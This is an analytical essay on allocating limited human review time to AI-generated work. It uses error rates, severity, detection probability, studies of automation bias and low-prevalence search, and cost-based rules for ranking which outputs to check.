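All these ratings describe the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the advice as complete. A trial in the revision shows why actual harm may differ. In it, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Wu and colleagues scored the plans the same way as the models' advice. Access to AI improved the scores, but many physicians made little use of it and left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone.

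People therefore drop some of an AI's good advice, add good ideas of their own, and presumably drop some of its bad advice too. A severity estimate based on the AI's text alone could be too high or too low. The trial's results can't correct that estimate, because the trial scored written plans and did not follow patients.

### What can court penalties show?

Court penalties are in dollars, so they might seem to measure an error's severity directly. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material, mostly fake citations. Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

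In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries in the database that involved a lawyer, of which 158 recorded a monetary penalty. The median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. An estimate of severity should use the mean rather than the median, and the two can differ widely. The largest penalty alone adds about $700 to the mean of the 158 cases but barely changes the median. The penalties include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

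Most recorded cases end without a large penalty. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that in a separate Canadian count of 284 decisions, 42% led to a warning, 35% to no recorded sanction and 23% to a severe sanction.

The greater difficulty is that Charlotin's database contains only errors that somebody noticed. An opponent or a judge has to spot the fake citation, the court has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about the cases in legal research databases. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed in court, so we can't calculate an error rate from the counts or an average cost from the penalties.

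The kinds of error in the records suggest that courts mainly catch the obvious ones. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misrepresentations of real ones. In the HalluHard results, unsupported claims were about four times as common as invented sources. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that judges spot invented cases more easily than subtle misreadings of real ones.

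The same problem makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and thinks the total is not large. But *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes false quotations and claims that are hard to discover, and quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes such forms. A shift from invented cases to misquoted real ones would lower the count even if lawyers filed as many errors as before.

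To turn a penalty into a severity, a law firm needs to know how often anyone notices an error and what an unnoticed one costs:

**s = chance of notice × cost if noticed + (1 − chance of notice) × cost if unnoticed**

Suppose courts notice one false citation in ten, and each one they notice costs the firm $3,000. If the other nine do no harm, the severity is $300 per false citation. If each of the nine weakens a client's case by $2,000 on average, the severity is $2,100, of which $1,800 comes from errors that don't appear in any database.

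### What if one error in a thousand carries most of the loss?

Even a company that can trace the cost of every error may get the average badly wrong. In the monthly example, the severity of spreadsheet errors is $1,000. Suppose 999 errors in every 1,000 cost $100 each, and one, perhaps a misplaced decimal in a large payment, costs $900,000. The average is about $1,000, but one error accounts for 90% of the loss. Statisticians call such costs heavy-tailed.

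The company now looks up the costs of 100 past errors. The sample has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of including no expensive errors. In that case the company estimates s at $100, a tenth of the true value, and concludes that unchecked spreadsheets cost it $5,000 a month, the same as the letters, when the true figure is $50,000. If the sample includes one expensive error, the estimate is about $9,100, nine times the true value. Each additional one raises the estimate further, so no sample of 100 gives an estimate that is close to correct.

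Waiting for more data doesn't help much. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 errors to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one expensive error, which would take five years at 50 errors a month. It would need about 81,000 errors, or 135 years of records, to bring the standard error of the average down to $100. Wu and colleagues likewise warn that reviewing samples of medical advice can miss rare but severe failures.

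Estimating common and rare errors separately works better. The company's records are good enough to show that an ordinary error costs about $100. For rare, expensive errors, it can look at the largest payment in a spreadsheet, how often staff have narrowly avoided a disaster, and what insurers or similar companies have seen. These sources will give a range rather than a single number. If one error in 2,000 is expensive, severity is about $550, and if one in 500 is, it is about $1,900. The company can then check whether its plan for the reviewers would change within that range.

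The company can also redraw its domains, since an error in a spreadsheet that sets a $900,000 payment can cost far more than an error in one that lists meeting rooms. If the company put spreadsheets that control large payments in their own domain, most of the heavy tail of error costs would move there, and reviewers would know where to look for the most expensive errors.

### Does expected loss neglect catastrophe?

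Some calculations leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings when a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. This cuts the average cost of a task by a factor of 1.18, or about $55, but they acknowledge that the estimate excludes catastrophic mistakes. If one task in a thousand led to a $55,000 mistake, the saving would disappear.

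The more serious objection is that expected loss ignores whether a company can survive the error, even when every cost and probability is right. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $900,000 as equal to a certain loss of $900. A company with $500,000 in reserves can pay $900 many times over, but it may not survive the larger loss. Averages are a good guide when good months can offset bad ones, which can't happen if one loss bankrupts the company.

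One reply is to give large losses extra weight. The company might count every dollar of an error's cost above $100,000 three times. The $900,000 error then counts as $2.5 million, and the severity of spreadsheet errors rises from about $1,000 to about $2,600. Only the severity term in the formula changes. But somebody has to choose the multiplier, and the company's records give no basis for choosing three over ten. Weighting each error separately also misses large losses that build up from smaller errors. Ten errors of $90,000 would do the same damage as the $900,000 error but get no extra weight. Weighting the total loss over a period would include them and be more accurate, but the company could no longer calculate each domain's cost separately and add up the results.

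The company could instead cap the probability of the worst outcome and then minimise expected loss among the plans that stay within the cap. With no checks, 50 spreadsheet errors reach use each month, and the chance that at least one of them is a $900,000 error is 4.9%. If the cap is 3% and checks catch 60% of errors regardless of size, reviewers have to check at least 65% of the spreadsheets. That takes about half of their 20,000 minutes, and they can spend the rest wherever it prevents the most expected loss.

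A cap suits losses the company could not recover from, because managers can discuss a 3% chance of ruin more easily than a multiplier. A cap can also show that checking isn't enough. A 3% monthly chance of ruin comes to 31% over a year, so the company would probably want a lower cap. But even checking every spreadsheet leaves a 2% monthly chance, and getting below that would require a more thorough check or another safeguard, such as a second signature on large payments.

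Both replies still depend on the probability of the rare error, which the company knows least well. If one error in 500 is the expensive kind, rather than one in 1,000, even checking every spreadsheet leaves about a 4% chance each month that one gets through, so reviewers can't meet the 3% cap. The second signature would reduce the risk in either case.

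## How likely is a check to catch an error?

If the invented company checks every spreadsheet, it still has a 2% monthly chance of a ruinous error, because its checks miss four in ten spreadsheet errors (a detection chance, q, of 0.6). The example assumes values of q from 0.9 for letters to 0.5 for code changes. A real company can't calculate q from its records, because they list only the errors that reviewers found.

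### Why are some errors harder to catch than others?

A reviewer can catch some errors just by reading the output, such as the wrong customer's name in a letter's greeting. Others are found only by redoing part of the work, because a total that wrongly includes a subsidiary looks like any other total. To find an omission, the reviewer has to check the source document, because a contract summary reads as smoothly without the renewal clause as with it.

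Lijo planted wrong figures in AI-written financial briefs and had an AI reviewer check the briefs against company filings, with a limited number of lookups. The reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures that were taken from another company in the same brief and so appeared twice in the draft. It caught only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error, such as a figure from the wrong period.

Sometimes the material under review doesn't contain the evidence needed to catch an error. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five AI models as code reviewers. Four found none of the bugs that make a program slow, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. A database query's speed, for example, depends on how much data it has to search, which a proposed code change doesn't show.

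The AI reviewers tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) had the most trouble catching omissions. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions.

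Omissions are also common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes that found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions, so errors in some domains may be both severe and unlikely to be caught. A checklist of what the output must contain can make missing items easier to notice. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, and suggests that doctors focus their review there.

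### When is a better check worth more than extra checks?

One check prevents an average loss of p × q × s, so a low q can offset a high error rate and a high severity. An unchecked contract summary costs the company $400 on average, and an unchecked spreadsheet costs $50. If reviewers spend 15 minutes reading each summary without opening the contract, and catch only 5% of the errors because most are omissions, each check prevents $20 of loss. Spending the same 15 minutes on a spreadsheet prevents $30.

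If the company's reviewers open the contract, the check takes 20 minutes, catches 70% of errors and prevents $280 in expected losses. The company therefore shouldn't conclude that its reviewers would be better used checking the spreadsheets.

A check can also become more accurate without taking longer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates each check ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who saw the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly and named the faulty step with 66.1% accuracy. Students who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram scored 85.6% and 85.2%. The diagram group averaged 58 seconds per solution and the plain-text group 65, though that difference could be due to chance.

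If accuracy at naming the faulty step is a fair measure of q, the chance that a check catches an error, students with plain text would have to check 29% more solutions to find as many errors as students with the diagram. Once reviewers check every output in a domain, only a better check can reduce the errors that remain. Switching from plain text to the diagram would cut the share of errors missed from 34% to 15%.

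### How often do people catch errors in AI output?

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. A survey can't show how many errors those checks catch, because researchers would need to know where the errors are.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare to judge 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had kept the reasoning but changed the conclusion, so a careful reader could notice the conflict without an outside source. The table gives the study's estimates of how often participants called an answer wrong.

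| Length of the answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

The professionals flagged correct short answers about as often as wrong ones, so their flags didn't help identify errors. A company with such reviewers could not use the false-alarm correction for its error rate, because q − a would be close to zero. The estimates are rough, and the 25% could be anywhere from 13% to 42%. The advantage of medium-length answers may also be due to the particular questions, since only seven wrong answers covered all three lengths.

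The students in Zhou and colleagues' study did much better, but they checked short arithmetic, and nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average.

A cardiology trial gives more encouraging evidence about how well experts catch errors. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses, and doctors who supervised the system identified most of them. They often described the fabrications as mild. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any error they didn't notice.

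### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

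| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison exaggerates the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study without this problem, in which wrong AI advice pushed the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals below its baseline.

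The same review reports that automation bias grows as an output gets harder to verify. So when a check requires redoing the work, errors are harder to find and the reviewer is also more inclined to trust the AI. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A reviewer who never looks for a renewal clause because the summary doesn't mention one makes the second kind of mistake. The company could ask its reviewers to note the main terms of a contract before reading the AI's summary. This takes longer, but it gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's.

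People also work with AI output in different ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people used a chatbot that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first, and some accepted false statements despite hesitating. A company's q is therefore an average over reviewers who may differ widely.

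### The prevalence effect

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a prevalence effect that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005. People searching for rare targets are also quicker to decide that nothing is there, according to *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015).

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of the images contain one. Later studies have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when people looked for several targets at once, the more common a target was, the more often they detected it. This suggests that reviewers might catch a domain's usual mistakes and still miss the unusual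 one, which can be the most harmful. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributes misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

These experiments used simple visual targets, such as a letter T among Ls, and reading a contract is a different task. But if the prevalence effect carries over to reading, the experiments on AI output overstate the chance of detecting an error in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Errors appeared in 90% of the solutions that Zhou and colleagues showed, 47% of Friedman and colleagues' answers and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, compared with 1% to 8% of outputs in the invented company.

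A reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter as much as the rate itself. In another of Lijo's experiments, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. An AI reviewer told the true rate let none of them through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error it looked up, so errors got through only because it checked fewer figures. Warning the reviewer not to trust the 3% figure barely helped. The experiment used one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it isn't evidence about people, but it shows how a reviewer could keep checking too little in a domain that used to be reliable.

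### What happens to the formula if q falls with p?

The loss formula treats p and q as separate numbers. Suppose an update to the AI system cuts the error rate in contract summaries from 8% to 2%. If q stays at 0.7, the value of a check falls in proportion. If reviewers become less alert and q falls to 0.5, it falls further:

| | Before the update | After, with q = 0.7 | After, with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
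| Error rate | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss that one check prevents | $280 | $70 | $50 |
| Errors left after checking all 500 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

A check in a reliable domain may therefore be worth less than the product, which is a reason to move some ordinary checks elsewhere. But more errors also remain in the domain than the company expects, so improving the check becomes more valuable.

The company could easily overlook the drop in q. Reviewers who read all 500 summaries after the update would find 5 errors, or 1%. Dividing by the old q of 0.7 gives an estimated error rate of 1.4%, but the true rate is 2%. The company should measure q again whenever p changes a lot.

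### Measuring q with planted errors

The most direct way to measure q is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose the company plants one error in each of 40 contract summaries. In 20 it changes a date or an amount, and in the other 20 it deletes a clause. It mixes these summaries into the reviewers' normal work and keeps a list of the planted errors so it can remove them all before a client sees the summaries. The reviewers catch 18 of the 20 changes and 8 of the 20 deletions.

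The overall rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 78%. But this assumes that half of the real errors are omissions, as in the planted set. If omissions make up three quarters of the real errors, the estimate becomes

**q = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525**

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is hard to achieve. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that AI models found nearly all of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 of its own planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all, so a reviewer would be right to pass those 2.

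Even valid planted errors tend to be too easy. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared planted and real bugs in the same chip designs. Twelve AI reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) but 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a score that combines missed bugs and false alarms fell by 92% on real bugs alone. The gap varies greatly, but both results suggest a company should treat a q estimated from planted errors as an upper limit.

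Too many planted errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. Planting forty in one month would double the number of faulty summaries, so it would be better to spread them over several months. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spreads 12 errors over three copies of each paper for the same reason. It also includes a clean copy to measure false alarms, which a company needs to measure too.

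The extra alertness that planted errors produce is useful when the aim is to catch errors rather than to measure q. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a visual search and told participants afterwards whether they had answered correctly. This reduced the prevalence effect, but the benefit depended on how often each kind of target appeared among the known ones. Planting wrong dates may therefore do little to help checkers find missing clauses. The company also can't assume that q will stay at the measured level if it stops planting errors.

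### What can a second reviewer show?

Two reviewers who read the same outputs separately can estimate q from real errors. Suppose both read the same 200 contract summaries. Reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, of which 8 are the same. A found 8 of B's 10 errors, which suggests that A catches 80% of all errors. B found 8 of A's 12, or 67%. The total number of errors follows from the same reasoning:

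**total errors ≈ A's errors × B's errors / errors both found = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15**

Together, the two reviewers found 14 different errors, so about one remains. Because the numbers are small, the confidence interval for A's 80% runs from about 49% to 94%. The second reading takes another 4,000 minutes.

The calculation assumes that A's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether B found it. If some errors are hard for anyone to find, both reviewers will miss them and the estimate of q will be too high. Suppose the 200 summaries also contain five missing clauses that neither reviewer could notice without reading the contract. The estimate is still 15 errors, but the true total is 20 and A has caught only 60% of them. For the same reason, this method would not count the seven deletions that every system in Litvak's test missed.

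Combining the two methods shows how often reviewers miss the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, one of each of five types per document, and recorded which ones each AI review found. Because the total is known, the count includes errors that every reviewer missed. The study also shows a pitfall in scoring, since it counted genuine errors that were already in the documents as false alarms when reviewers found them.

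The two reviewers must not see each other's marks. Working together may not improve detection: *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that pairing searchers failed to remedy the prevalence effect. Of the remedies it covers, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that also increased false alarms.

If the two reviewers are independent and each catches 70% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The second reading adds only 21 percentage points to the first reading's 70, so a reviewer prevents more loss by reading a new contract summary than by rereading a colleague's, as long as some remain unread.

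### Can an automated check do the first pass?

An AI rater can score every output cheaply and leave fewer for people to check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to rely on the rater's score. Like Angelopoulos and colleagues, they call the cheap check weak and the expensive one strong. The best policy sets two thresholds on the weak score, which runs from 0 to 1. It rejects outputs below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

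This follows from choosing the cheapest action for each output: accepting it, rejecting it or having a person check it. Suppose a human check of a contract summary costs $20, using a summary that contains an error costs $5,000, and rewriting a sound summary costs $100. If the score gives the true chance that the summary is correct, accepting it is cheapest when the chance of an error is below $20 / $5,000, or 0.4%. Rejecting it is cheapest when the chance that it is correct is below $20 / $100, or 20%. Between these two thresholds, a human check is cheapest.

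Kiyani and colleagues assume the strong check is always right. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, their check is worth less, so the company should accept summaries with up to about a 0.6% chance of an error.

A useful score has to be calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of outputs that score 0.9 are correct. It also has to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. A rater that gave every contract summary a score of 0.92 would be perfectly calibrated, since 8% contain an error, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which ones to read.

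Real scores are rarely calibrated this well, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. Over time, it keeps the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of correct ones rejected close to targets the user sets. It sends a small random share of the clear cases to the strong check too, because otherwise nobody would notice if the rater began to accept faulty work.

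They tested the method on Sudoku puzzles, where it checked each step, and on maths problems, where it checked whole solutions:

| Task | Policy | Solved correctly | Strong checks per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Sudoku | Two thresholds | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Sudoku | Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Hardest maths | Strong check every time | 63.5% | 2.8 |
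| Hardest maths | Two thresholds | 60% | 2 |

For Sudoku, the method skipped almost half of the strong checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It skipped a smaller share for the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. The guarantee covers only the average over all outputs. If the company used one set of thresholds for all four domains, it could meet its overall target while letting through far too many contract errors, so each domain needs its own thresholds.

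A filter can also reject faulty work before anyone reads it, which is the aim of *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. One AI step splits a solution into parts and lists everything that might be wrong. Another examines each suspected error and rejects the solution only if it confirms that one is serious. Confirming errors was easier than finding them. On research-level maths, a model's score for separating sound from faulty cases was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors. On this standard measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

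With a 5% limit on wrongly rejected solutions, the method left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than a majority-style vote among repeated AI judgments did. Training the confirming step raised the reduction to 57%. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used for the test, so a company that sets a threshold on past work might exceed its limit on new work. Human reviewers could also use the split, because "Does the contract have a renewal clause that this summary leaves out?" is easier to answer than "Is this summary right?"

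The two-threshold rule sends people the doubtful cases, where errors are more common, while a filter that removes faulty work and passes on the rest makes errors rarer, which could trigger the prevalence effect. Suppose such a filter catches 24 of the 40 faulty contract summaries and rejects no sound ones. The reviewers then read 476 summaries with 16 errors, a rate of 3.4%. With a detection chance q of 0.7, they would miss about 5 of the 16. If q fell to 0.5 because errors were rarer and the filter had already removed the easier ones, they would miss 8, and the additional misses would cost the company about $16,000 a month.

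## Which domains should be checked first?

The invented company has an error rate, a severity and a detection chance for each domain, so it can compare ways to use its 20,000 minutes of checking. Checking every letter and a third of the spreadsheets would prevent $14,500 of the expected monthly loss. Checking half of the code changes would prevent $10,000. The best plan would prevent $160,000. The company can find that plan with one short calculation per domain if every check in a domain takes the same time.

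### Value per minute

The expected loss in a domain is n × p × s × (1 − f × q). Checking one more of the n outputs raises the fraction checked, f, by 1/n, so the loss falls by p × q × s. The number of outputs cancels out: checking a contract summary prevents 0.08 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $280 whether the company produces 500 summaries or 5,000. Dividing by t, the minutes a check takes, gives the value per minute:

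**value per minute = p × q × s / t**

| Domain | Loss one check prevents | Minutes per check | Value per minute | Minutes to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | $280 | 20 | $14 | 10,000 |
| Spreadsheets | $30 | 15 | $2 | 15,000 |
| Code changes | $10 | 20 | $0.50 | 40,000 |
| Letters | $0.90 | 3 | $0.30 | 15,000 |

Reviewers should finish the domain with the highest value per minute, then move to the next, until their time runs out. Checking the contract summaries takes 10,000 minutes and prevents $140,000 in expected losses. The remaining 10,000 minutes cover two thirds of the spreadsheets and prevent another $20,000, for a total of $160,000. Checking a quarter of every domain would take the same time and prevent less than a third as much.

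No plan does better, because any plan that checks some spreadsheets while contract summaries remain unread can be improved. Moving an hour from spreadsheets to contracts gives up four checks worth a total of $120 and adds three worth a total of $840. A similar swap improves any plan that spends time on a lower-ranked domain before finishing a higher-ranked one. This assumes that every check in a domain prevents the same expected loss, which holds if reviewers pick outputs at random.

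The best plan still leaves an expected loss of $135,000. The largest part, $60,000, comes from the contract summaries, because reviewers miss 30% of the errors in them. More checks of the same kind can't reduce this $60,000, because reviewers already read every summary under the plan.

The ranking also assumes that reviewers can use every minute, but they can check only 666 spreadsheets in the remaining time. That leaves 10 minutes for three letters, and the plan falls $17 short of $160,000. The shortfall can be serious when one check takes up much of the available time. For example, a reviewer with an hour left might have to choose between a 20-minute contract summary worth $280 and a 60-minute audit worth $600. The summary is worth more per minute, $14 to the audit's $10, but it leaves too little time for the audit. Adding two spreadsheets and three letters brings the total to only about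 $343. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that choosing the best set of whole checks is a knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The simple ranking is close enough when there are thousands of short checks.

### Why not rank by error rate or severity?

Ranking domains by severity alone would put code changes second, since a code error costs $2,000 and a spreadsheet error $1,000. After checking the contract summaries, reviewers would spend their remaining 10,000 minutes on 500 code changes and prevent $5,000 in losses. Spending that time on spreadsheets would prevent $20,000. Checking code prevents less because code errors are rare and a 20-minute check misses half of them.

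Ranking by error rate happens to give the best plan in this example because contracts and spreadsheets have the highest error rates. If 10% of the letters contained an error, checking letters would be worth $1.50 a minute, still less than checking spreadsheets. But reviewers who ranked by error rate would read all 5,000 letters first and have time for only 250 contract summaries. They would prevent $92,500 in losses, while the original plan would still prevent $160,000.

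Multiplying error rate by severity is better, but it doesn't account for whether a reviewer can correct the error. Park and colleagues tested this with 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. A reviewer could examine only 144. One method ranked the answers by their estimated chance of being wrong. Another multiplied that chance by severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct that type of error. Nearly all the answers selected by either method were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 from the first method and about 102 from the second. When Park and colleagues took answers already known to be wrong and ranked them by severity alone, reviewers could correct only about 8, because the most severe type of error had no clear correction.

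Part of this advantage came from the test's design. The researchers chose the weights for each type of error, and the type also largely determined whether an answer counted as correctable. Raising the weights for correctability by 0.2 removed the advantage. The second method also left more of the severe errors unread, and the test gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could correct. A company can withhold a faulty summary, so it should count an error as caught if the check keeps the output from being used.

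### How accurate do the estimates have to be?

The ranking can stay the same even if the estimates are far off. The confidence interval for the contract error rate runs from 4% to 15%, which makes checking contract summaries worth about $7 to $26 a minute, so they stay first. The estimated cost of a spreadsheet error ranges from $550 to $1,900, which makes checking spreadsheets worth $1.10 to $3.80 a minute, so they stay second. Code changes would match spreadsheets, at $2 a minute, if their error rate were 4% rather than 1%, or if each error cost $8,000 rather than $2,000.

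Domains with similar values are easy to put in the wrong order, but the mistake costs little. If the company checked letters before code changes, it would lose 20 cents for every minute spent on letters instead of code.

### What is one more minute worth?

If the company had one more minute of reviewer time, it would spend it on spreadsheets and prevent $2 of expected loss. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget. It depends on where the current budget runs out:

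| Minutes already available | Use of the next minute | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | Contract summaries | $14 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | Spreadsheets | $2 |
| 25,000 to 65,000 | Code changes | $0.50 |
| 65,000 to 80,000 | Letters | $0.30 |

A manager can compare the shadow price with the cost of a reviewer. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, another 5,000 minutes would cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 in losses. Reviewers would then have checked every spreadsheet, and the next minute would be worth only 50 cents.

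Hiring a half-time reviewer would produce a larger net gain than hiring a full-time one. A half-time reviewer would cost $4,800 and prevent $9,600 in losses, a gain of $4,800. A full-time reviewer, with 9,600 minutes a month, would cost $9,600 and prevent $12,300, a gain of $2,700. The existing team's average of $8 a minute ($160,000 prevented in 20,000 minutes) overstates the value of adding a reviewer, because most of it comes from contract summaries that the team already checks.

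Unlike the ranking, the hiring decision depends on the dollar amounts. If the company had overestimated every severity threefold, another minute of checking would prevent only 67 cents of loss, so hiring at $1 a minute would lose money.

The shadow price rises as AI output grows. If output in every domain grew by 30% a year and the team stayed the same size, contract summaries alone would fill the 20,000 minutes after about 2.6 years, and another minute would be worth $14. Naito calculates that doubling review capacity, with no further hiring, would also postpone overload by about 2.6 years at this growth rate.

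### The break-even error rate

A check is worth paying for if the loss it prevents, p × q × s, exceeds its cost. With w for the cost of a reviewer's minute, the check costs w × t. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

**break-even error rate = w × t / (q × s)**

At $1 a minute, a code check costs $20, and the break-even rate is $20 / (0.5 × $2,000) = 2%.

| Domain | Break-even error rate | Actual error rate |
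|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 0.6% | 8% |
| Spreadsheets | 2.5% | 5% |
| Code changes | 2% | 1% |
| Letters | 6.7% | 2% |

The company shouldn't pay reviewers $1 a minute to correct code changes or letters, because a $20 code check prevents only $10 of expected loss and a $3 letter check prevents only 90 cents. Repair costs would raise the break-even error rate further. If rewriting a faulty letter costs $20, checking letters breaks even at an error rate of about 11%.

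These rates apply when the company can buy more or less reviewer time. If it has already committed to paying for 20,000 minutes, the cost of a minute spent on code is the loss that minute could have prevented elsewhere, which here is $2 in the spreadsheets. The break-even rate for code therefore doubles to 4%. But if reviewers finish the spreadsheets early, they should go on to the code changes, because the company is paying for their time anyway.

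A manager can also apply the rule using the share of checks that find an error, without estimating how likely a check is to catch an error that is present. If a code check costs $20 and an undetected error costs $2,000, checking code breaks even when one check in 100 finds an error, while checking contract summaries breaks even at one in 250.

Lijo derives a similar threshold for a reviewer who can stop checking at any time. It is the average number of minutes needed to find an existing defect, divided by the minutes saved by catching it. In his example, a repair takes 10 minutes, an escaped defect takes 600, and finding a defect takes 5 on average, so the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. He calculates that a company would need 352 checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low. Requiring this confidence is stricter than minimising expected loss,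 which requires only a best estimate of the average error rate.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers faced the same decision long before AI. They can inspect purchased parts on arrival, or put them straight into production and repair the products that fail. In *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming shows that inspecting every part or none is usually cheapest.

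He assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a final test and that a good part never does. Inspecting one part costs k₁. Taking apart, repairing and retesting a product with a defective part costs k₂. Finding a good replacement costs k on average, whenever the manufacturer discovers the defect. If a share p of parts are defective, the average costs per part are:

- **with inspection: k₁ + p × k**
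- **without inspection: p × (k₂ + k)**

The replacement cost appears in both and cancels out. Inspection is cheaper if k₁ is less than p × k₂, or

**p > k₁ / k₂**

This is the break-even error rate with k₁ as the cost of a check, k₂ as the severity and a detection chance of 1.

In one of Deming's cases, a television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. The engineer in charge thought he didn't need statistical quality control because he was inspecting everything. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were faulty. The actual rate was about 1.5 in 10,000, so testing cost almost 30 cents more per circuit than it saved. For a television with 60 circuits, that came to nearly $18, almost 10% of the manufacturing cost.

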